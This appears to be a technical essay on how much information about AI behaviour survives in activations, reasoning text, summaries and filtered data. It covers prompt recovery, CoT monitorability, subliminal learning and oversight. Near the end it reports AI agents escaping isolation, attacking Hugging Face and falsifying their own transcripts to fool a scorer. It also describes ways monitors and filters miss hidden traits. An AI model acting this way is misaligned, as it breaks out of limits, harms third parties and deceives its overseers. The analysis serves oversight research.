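1. Every operation in the network is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is a real-analytic function of the weights too.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero on a circle. A circle has no area, so a point picked at random in the plane has probability zero of landing on it.
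3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because someone could choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. If the prompts first differ at the third token, for instance, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) can copy that token to the last position.
4. Training starts from random weights, which avoid the zero set with probability one. A step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights, but it does not squash a region with volume into a set without any. The weights therefore still avoid the zero set after any finite number of steps.

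The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once. An engineer could still deliberately create an exception, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

Real computers round their numbers, which the proof does not cover, and rounding must give some prompts the same last vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, so telling apart all possible prompts of 4,000 tokens takes about 67,900 bits, more than one vector can hold. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the vectors at all 4,000 positions together have more than enough bits to tell them all apart.

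The evidence that rounding does not give different ordinary prompts the same vector comes from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code through several open models and compared every pair of last vectors, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. For Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs and no collisions. Compressing the weights of other models to 4 or 8 bits also caused no collisions.

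The SIPIT algorithm recovers prompts from activations. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and does the same for the second, and so on. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. On 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. Nobody has shown how to recover the prompt efficiently from the last vector alone, although the theorem implies that the information is there.

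The search method greatly affects how many prompts are recovered. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different algorithm on GPT-2's vectors for ten-token prompts. It recovered 35% of prompts exactly with its fastest settings, 67% with its standard ones and 97.5% with the longest and widest search. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison. The vectors always contained enough information to identify the prompts, so the differences come entirely from how it was extracted. Most errors were common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others.

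### Why recovering the prompt is not reading the model

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true of information about the input, but their theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it cannot show what a model learned in training.

Suppose a model with a secret loyalty and a model without one read the same prompt. SIPIT would recover that prompt from either model's activations, so an auditor who had already seen the prompt would learn nothing about the loyalty from recovering it.

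We also can't tell from the theorem what the model computed in a run. Suppose the prompt contains the product of two large primes. The activations determine the prompt, and the prompt determines the primes, so in Shannon's sense the activations carry full information about the primes. But the model may not have factored the number, and a probe could fail to find the primes for that reason.

A reader who knows the model's weights can compute the activations from the text, and the theorem shows that, apart from rounding, the activations also determine the text. For that reader, the activations and the text therefore carry the same Shannon information about any property of the run.

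### From activations to output probabilities

The network turns its final vector into scores and then into probabilities. The last conversion loses information, because adding 1 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the one-to-one result to probabilities, showing that there is zero probability that two different prompts give the same probabilities for every possible next token.

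Simple algebra suggests why the output probabilities lose so little of the information in the final vector. At temperature 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens therefore gives almost 128,000 equations for a few thousand unknowns, which is normally more than enough to solve for the vector. Solving them requires the weights and precise probabilities for many tokens. An interface that reports only rounded probabilities for the few most likely tokens provides far less information.

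Other researchers have recovered prompts from probabilities without using the weights directly. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to guess the prompt from next-token probabilities, and Nazir and colleagues (2025) recovered more prompts exactly by using the probabilities from a series of tokens. Neither method is guaranteed to recover the exact prompt.

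A reader who sees only sampled replies can still identify a hidden instruction, given enough of them. Hu and colleagues consider a model that answers many questions under a hidden system prompt s*. Someone tries to explain the replies with another prompt s and measures how surprising they are under it. On average, the loss is

L(s) = average H(p_s*) + average D(p_s* ‖ p_s)

where p_s is the distribution of replies to a question under prompt s, and the averages run over questions. The first term is the same for every s. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. By the one-to-one result, that happens only for the true prompt, so with unlimited replies the true prompt fits best.

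Finding that prompt is a hard search problem. Hu and colleagues told a small Qwen model in its system prompt to love a certain animal, and collected 10,000 of its continuations of number sequences. Their search method found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Most of the standard methods they tried never named it. One of these found gibberish strings with a loss of 0.461, close to the successful method's 0.437. The true prompt scored 0.410 and an empty prompt scored 0.523. A prompt could therefore fit the continuations well without giving a readable explanation of them.

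### From probabilities to one sampled token

Sampling is the first step that necessarily discards a lot of information. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B takes 65,536 bits to store, while the token it leads to can carry at most 17 bits. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) use a similar contrast in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* to argue that models probably do reasoning that never appears in the text.

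However, the ratio compares storage, and a large vector can hold very little information. A ten-token prompt has at most 170 bits of entropy. For someone who knows the weights, all the activations computed from that prompt also carry at most 170 bits, even though they fill millions of bits of memory. The hidden property may also take few bits to specify. An auditor needs 3.8 bits to identify which of 14 behaviours a model has, and these would fit easily into one token.

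How much a sampled token reveals about a property depends on how strongly the token depends on that property. Suppose a loyal model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.6 and a clean model with probability 0.5, and the auditor's model is equally likely to be either. Seeing the probabilities would tell the auditor which model it is, which is one full bit, but a single sampled answer gives only 0.007 bits, even though a token can carry up to 17. The auditor would need about 265 independent answers to keep the false positive and false negative rates both at 5%.

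Repeated runs can recover the lost information, as in this example, but only if the property affects the probabilities. A computation can also affect the answer without any of its steps appearing in the text. Baherwani and colleagues studied this case.

### Extra computation on meaningless tokens

Thirteen models answered short problems with no chance to write out any reasoning. In some runs, a sequence of meaningless tokens came between the question and the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, but the models still computed activations at each token. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points in these runs. The table gives results for one such sequence on 1,000 problems of each kind.

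| Model | Arithmetic: without, with | Multiplication: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

The paper's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. The researchers couldn't stop the model from writing out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, and the remaining questions were probably easier. Comparisons between models are also risky. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when the researchers ran it themselves and 99.3% through an outside service, a difference as large as many of the gains.

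Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to count variables in a piece of code and trained probes to predict the correct answer from its activations at the meaningless tokens. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. In a late layer, the probes reached 70% with a helpful sequence, 55% with an unhelpful sequence and 56% in a comparison without one. An activation monitor might therefore detect work that a text monitor would miss, although the model does not necessarily use an answer that a probe can decode.

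Another experiment weakens the case that the gains come from hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the meaningless tokens from receiving any information about the question, so the model couldn't work on the question at those tokens. Most of the gain remained. In multiplication without worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without the extra tokens, 60.9% with them, and 60.7% with them blocked. The researchers suggest that the tokens may instead change how the model distributes its attention.

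Baherwani and colleagues also gave models a second rule to follow while multiplying: reply "N/A" if the product is odd. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without meaningless tokens and in 44.5% with them, and its multiplication did not get worse. Two harder rules brought no significant gains. The improvement on the first rule is less striking because the model could follow it without computing the product, which is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit. The researchers had also written the rule into the prompt. The experiment shows that a model can perform a small additional task without writing out its steps, but, as the researchers point out, it does not show a model evading a monitor.

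The researchers' attempts to strengthen the effect by training mostly failed. In one experiment, they rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering a second question correctly while keeping any discussion of it out of its reasoning about the first. The model wrote empty reasoning about the first question and answered the second with 96.5% accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the reasoning about the first question with a single random token, so that reasoning had not contained a coded message.

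### Answers that a probe finds before a reader does

In ordinary use a model writes out reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues measured how far this text lags behind the activations in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

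At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer using the three methods described above: training a probe, interrupting the model, and having a separate language model read the text so far. A simple probe on single tokens did little better than chance. The probe that worked pooled the activations of all the tokens so far and learned how much weight to give each one.

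On the recall questions, the probe and the interruptions were highly accurate from the start, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to such questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

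The pattern was different for the science questions. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference in slope near zero means that both improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the monitor still lagged somewhat behind the probe on the science questions, which were harder.

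The text lacked a statement of the answer that an outside reader could recognise, but these figures do not measure how much information it lacked. The monitor had to report whether the reasoning had reached an answer, and it could reply "N/A" if not. Boppana and colleagues chose this format to discourage it from solving the question itself. A monitor that solved the easy questions could have predicted many of the model's answers from the prompt alone. The interruptions also found the answer early, using only the text so far and the model's weights, which suggests that the information was not missing.

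Some of the text did reflect what the probe found. Per step, backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were more than twice as common in DeepSeek-R1's other responses to the recall questions as in the 215 confident ones. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a second thought appeared and when the probe's prediction changed. A monitor could therefore use such phrases as a sign of general uncertainty, but not to tell when the model made a decision.

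### Tasks that need written reasoning

The difference between the two sets of questions fits a general argument about when models must write their reasoning down. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so it can do at most 94 rounds of computation in sequence between reading a token and choosing the next one. Once it writes an intermediate result as a token, it can start again from the first layer with that result as input. Meaningless tokens provide more places to compute in parallel, but they can't pass a result back to the first layer because they are fixed in advance.

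A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues (2025) state the implication for monitoring in their title, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Guan and colleagues, however, tested a case where the model could lie without reasoning. Its tools had failed, so it could not complete the task, but it could claim to have done the work. The researchers found lies that the reasoning text did not reveal.

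The argument implies that the text must carry the intermediate results, but not that they must be in a form anyone other than the model can read. Finding out whether monitors can read them requires measurement.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, offers the broadest measurement so far. The researchers define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, which makes it depend on both the text and the monitor. Their example is a truthful explanation in French, which is useless to a monitor that reads no French. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The three types differ in where the correct verdict comes from:

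- *Intervention* evaluations change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use mathematics and physics problems for which experts have listed the theorems that any solution must use. The monitor has to find one of these solutions in the reasoning.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations have a visible result. If an impossible programming task passes its tests, for example, the model must have cheated.

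Guan and colleagues avoid plain accuracy, which rewards a monitor for always giving the commoner verdict. They multiply the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate, or TPR) by the share of negative cases that it passes (the true negative rate, or TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that ignores the text scores at most 0.25 on average, which it reaches by flagging a random half of the cases. The monitor of cheating programs in *Monitorability Is Trainable* improved from 0.01 to 0.35 on this measure. A score reliably above 0.25 means that the flags carry some information about the property, and by the data processing inequality, so does the text the monitor read.

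Two of the three types of evaluation need adjusted scoring. In process evaluations, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used a wrong method, so there are no clear negative cases and the score counts only hits. In intervention evaluations, nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model chooses the hinted option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least this share.

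This is a lenient standard. If the model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint accounts for 94% of the matching answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of them and still receive the maximum score.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reading only a model's reasoning gave significantly higher scores than reading only its actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer) at every level of reasoning effort. Guan and colleagues call the scores from actions alone "middling". Reading both generally gave the best results. Longer reasoning usually led to higher scores. Among the outside models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest on its reasoning but relatively high on its actions.

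Monitors can do better by reading the reasoning, even though an ideal reader of the output judges properties of that output at least as well as an ideal reader of the reasoning. That result doesn't cover many of these tests, which concern why a model gave an answer or how it reached it, because two runs can give the same answer for different reasons. In the tests of outcome properties, a real monitor may find a stated intention to cheat easier to recognise than the cheating itself.

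The suite detected a model that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read. They rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and the suite's scores fell. The scores kept falling after the length had stabilised, when some of the reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". When the researchers instead penalised only the mention of three specific topics, the scores fell slightly in just one of the evaluations.

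Guan and colleagues found no lasting decline over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that larger runs might differ. They used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. Some low scores reflect disputable labels. For instance, when a model tried to sabotage a task and failed, the monitor raised an alarm that the official label sometimes counted as false.

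OpenAI has since released part of the suite, and other researchers have used it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, which writes whole blocks of text at a time, with Gemma, an ordinary model. It reports similar monitorability, although DiffusionGemma's reasoning is shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that the Beam model matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, on the process tasks. Neither result suggests a general decline in monitorability.

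### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reports that Astra had significantly lower "full-context" monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Because this comparison holds length fixed, shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decline.

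OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Its evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence of Astra's ability to evade than of its tendency to do so. OpenAI reports no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit would fit the argument from necessity. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across its alignment evaluations.

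The cause of the decline is unclear. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. If the report is correct, Astra can do more steps in sequence without writing them down, so fewer tasks would require visible reasoning.

Forkast also reports that Astra scored 60.9% on tests of controllability, which measure how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%. A more controllable model might be better able to keep something out of its reasoning, but scores on controllability and monitoring tests are not reliably correlated. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares the two across 12 models and finds that their relationship depends on the kind of instruction and on the monitoring test.

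A lower score can mean that Astra's text contains less information about the property, or that the monitor extracts less of the information in the text. If a stronger monitor scored higher on the same transcripts, that would show that the first monitor had missed information, but if it did no better, either explanation could still be true.

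## Filtered transcripts and summaries

Monitors often read a model's text after a filter has deleted parts of it or another model has condensed it. Neither the filter nor the second model can add information about a hidden property unless it has another source. How much information they remove depends on the property.

### One summary, two questions

Suppose a coding agent works through 40 steps and leaves a log of 20,000 tokens. A summariser reduces the log to three sentences: "The agent looked for the cause of a failing test. It corrected a date format. All the tests now pass." The first question is whether the task succeeded. If success means that all the tests pass, and the summariser always reports this correctly, the summary is a sufficient statistic for success, so the log provides no further information about it. If 80% of runs succeed, the log and the summary each carry 0.72 bits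 of information about success.

The next day, someone asks whether the agent opened a file it was not given. The log shows that it did, at step 23. Suppose agents do this in 10% of runs, and the summariser never mentions it because nobody asked it to. The log carries 0.47 bits about whether the agent opened the file. The summary may carry a little, because opening the file can be related to success. If every agent that opens such a file succeeds, a reported success raises the probability that the agent opened it from 10% to 12.5%, and the summary carries 0.03 bits. The best guess is still "no" whether or not the summary reports success, so even an ideal reader of the summary misses every case.

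Instructing the summariser to mention such files would help. If it then reports 60% of the cases and never raises a false alarm, the summary carries at least 0.23 bits, about half of what the log carries. For a reader who knows about the instruction, a summary that mentions no such file also lowers the probability from 10% to 4%.

No short summary can be sufficient for every question, because one possible question is what the log contains, word for word, and a summary that answered it would have to determine the whole log. If the log's 20,000 tokens carry one bit each on average, specifying them takes 20,000 bits, while a 60-token summary can carry at most about 1,000. Whoever writes a summary before knowing the question has to guess which details will matter. An operator who keeps the log can go back to it for details the summary left out. The investigating agent of Sheshadri and colleagues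 read summaries of test conversations and could likewise go back to the full conversations.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider's summariser may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction from a model's reasoning, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The results of Boppana and colleagues suggest that removing backtracking also removes a sign of uncertainty. An ideal monitor would know how often the summariser exaggerates and correct for it, but a reader who trusts the summary without correcting for this could end up worse informed than one who reads nothing.

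### A trait that passes through a filter

Deleting every mention of a topic can leave information about that topic in the remaining text. The best-known evidence is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. The experiment has four steps, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it:

1. A system prompt tells a *teacher* model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
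2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A *student* model trains on the remaining sequences, without seeing the system prompt. It starts from the same weights as the teacher.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often answers that it likes cats. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 25,800 sequences, and in their most favourable setup it then named the cat 87% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the same model without this training named the target animal about 5% of the time, averaged over four animals.

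The filter worked as intended, since no animal appears in the data. But the system prompt also changed the digits' probabilities, and the filter did not undo that. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues found the effect depends on a few tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. When the student's training skipped those tokens, the effect disappeared.

The teacher and student generally need to start from the same weights for transfer to occur. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have shown reliable transfer only between models with the same initial weights, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. Students with different initial weights receive the same digits but differ in what information they can use from them.

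According to Hu and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues proved that subliminal learning is to be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this change in the teacher's direction has the sign of

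Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. The input can be a number sequence, and the change in the weights can still affect answers about animals. If the two models start from unrelated weights, Δ is not small and the approximation fails. (In the experiment above, the teacher has a prompt instead of different weights and the student learns from sampled tokens, so the calculation is only a guide.)

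### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments train the student with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. The *rank*, r, limits how complex the correction can be. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the factors B and A have only 65,536 in total.

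Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 sequences at many LoRA ranks. The trait transferred best at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues traced the poor results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences, a student under full training still named the cat only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different sequences, the trait transferred strongly under full training and at every rank they tested.

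LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it greatly reduces the amount of data the student needs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports similar results. In a different Qwen model trained on 100,000 sequences, the log-probability of the trait answer rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Fully trained "cat" students still generated cats more often than the original model did.

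The number of different sequences mattered more than the amount of training. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, Feng and colleagues' higher-rank students still showed a weaker preference than students that had made two passes over 25,800. Repeating a sequence adds no new information about the teacher. The preference kept rising slowly during those 40 passes, however, so a student can take a long time to extract the information already in the data.

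Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, excluding rates that made its writing incoherent. This is a fair way to test whether transfer is possible, but it overstates how much transfer an ordinary training run would produce. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and no meaningful transfer of a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

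Nief and colleagues also found that a test for hidden traits can miss one if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. They trained a student to imitate a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student's answers named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results do not contradict this. They also found that direct questions can miss a trait, because many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the target animal in stories or everyday advice.

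### Putting the signal into words

A student model can learn a trait from number sequences even if no one can detect the trait by reading them. Hu and colleagues recovered hidden prompts with a search method called SALVE, which produces a readable description. They first trained a *soft prompt*, a set of 128 vectors that replaces a written system prompt and makes the sequences as probable as possible. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt and built a written version sentence by sentence, keeping the candidates that best fit the data.

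Nearly all the resulting prompts named the right animal. When Hu and colleagues gave the prompts to the model, it named that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the true prompts. SALVE also recovered the trait from sequences that had almost no effect on students. Two Llama models, for instance, learned very little from the usual training on their teachers' sequences. After the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, both models picked up the trait, so the information had been in the data even though the usual training had failed to extract it.

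SALVE uses the model's weights and 10,000 replies, far more than a monitor reading one transcript has. A language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples from the dataset and scores for its earlier attempts never named the animal in 20 runs. Hu and colleagues also cite Cloud and colleagues' finding that language models can't infer the trait by inspecting the data. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by changing its activations instead of its prompt.

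These experiments show that the trait affects the text, but none of them had a monitor name the trait from a single reply. A single reply may still contain some information about the trait. The average loss on the number sequences was 0.410 under the true prompts and 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt. The difference of 0.106 estimates the divergence between replies under the two prompts, and its size suggests that it is in nats per token. If so, a 30-token reply would favour the true prompt by 3.2 nats on average, or odds of about 24 to 1.

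An ideal monitor that had the weights and only had to choose between these two prompts would then usually be right after one reply. Naming the animal is much harder. A prompt about loving cats differs from the default in many ways, but a prompt about loving dogs may change the digits in much the same way. A real monitor also isn't given two candidate prompts to choose between.

### Filters that look for meaning, and filters that add information

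Ordinary prose gives a reader more to recognise than number sequences do, but a filter can still miss a teacher model's preference in it. In *phantom transfer*, which Feng and colleagues attribute to Draganov and colleagues (2026), a teacher with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Rules remove answers that refer to the country, and a language model given the target removes any that seem to hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's.

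Follow-up studies found that those answers contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify. This may explain why the trait can pass between unrelated models, since both models can use clues in the text's meaning. One filter missed these traces even though it was set up to look for the preference, but that did not show that nobody could detect the preference in the remaining text.

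A filter can also put information into a dataset. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) devised a method called *logit-linear selection*, which starts from existing pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Nobody wrote these pairs with a hidden instruction in mind. The method scores each pair by how much an instruction s shifts a model towards the preferred reply r⁺ over the rejected reply r⁻, for a prompt p:

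w = ln [π(r⁺|p,s)/π(r⁻|p,s)] − ln [π(r⁺|p)/π(r⁻|p)]

If the model assigns the preferred reply twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction and three times the probability with it, w is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The method keeps only high-scoring pairs. Hu and colleagues used a variant that adjusts for length, and an instruction to flatter the user, to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. All five models they trained on the selected pairs became more sycophantic.

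The selection carries information about the instruction even though the original collection carried none. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the filter had access to the instruction as well as the collection. The same can happen when someone who already knows about an incident chooses which transcripts an investigator will see. The choice can reveal something about the incident, or mislead an investigator who treats the selection as a random sample.

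### Who reads the original reasoning

OpenAI shows users of some models only a summary of the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons why a developer might withhold raw reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

Neither reason prevents a developer from answering specific questions about the text. It could run a monitor on the raw reasoning and give customers only the probability that, say, the agent used a file without permission. That would reveal little that a competitor could train on, and it would preserve everything the monitor had extracted about that question. But the developer would choose the questions and the monitor, and customers could not check the result.

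For this reason, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text. It quotes Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Outsiders can't reproduce an assessment like this without the model's raw reasoning.

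How much a customer loses by reading a summary has to be measured, and it depends on the reader. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much summaries and full reasoning texts help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit changed substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt. Both effects fit the theory described earlier. A weak reader may even do better with less text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that long-winded reasoning has handicapped weak models in oversight tasks.

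However, detecting misconduct is a different task from judging whether an answer is correct. A summary would be expected to include the main argument for an answer, but it may leave out a brief remark about an unauthorised file. To measure that loss, researchers would have to give the same monitors both the summary and the full text of each run, and ask about conduct that the summariser was not instructed to report.

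### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence in unusual detail.

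Their two main records were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They could not test an explanation by rerunning the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. A set selected this way can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part, because it favours those that did. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a search for the message board's address. With the wider set, the investigators also corrected at least one misreading. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

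METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. The actions alone would fit either motive. But many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they had already worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data meant to prove success. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI had not implemented such a check. That expectation would explain why they wanted information about the scorer when they could already produce the answers.

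The same worry led some agents to falsify the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls where the agent secretly substituted a different command. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". A false entry may carry no information about the command that actually ran, in which case no analysis of that entry alone can recover the command. In this case, the agent also revealed the substitution in its reasoning, where it remarked that the trick had worked. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out having missed subtler uses.

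Other information was missing because some of the agents' messages went through other channels and resets of the agents' software environments erased parts of many transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period.

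The investigators also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and if the average was 3 million, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 22 years to read them all. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

One of these agents wrote up a case in which an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-looking description. The write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls the analysis "substantially misleading". The summariser had lost information that was still in the transcript, so the investigators could correct the error by going back to the transcript, but they could not do this for every case. They also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack,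 as the model behind about 5% of the agents, and that if it had lied in its analysis, the investigators might not have noticed.

Even the counts depended on what the AI readers searched for. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

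The public can see less of the evidence than the investigators could. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. That assurance covers the seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer. Someone with a new question, such as how many agents hesitated before joining the attack, would need the transcripts.

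## Audits of models with planted properties

METR's investigators had no known answer to check their account of the attack on Hugging Face against. Researchers can create a known answer by training a property into a model, and then ask an auditor who does not know the property to find it. If they vary what the auditor can access, they can measure how much it helps to read activations or weights.

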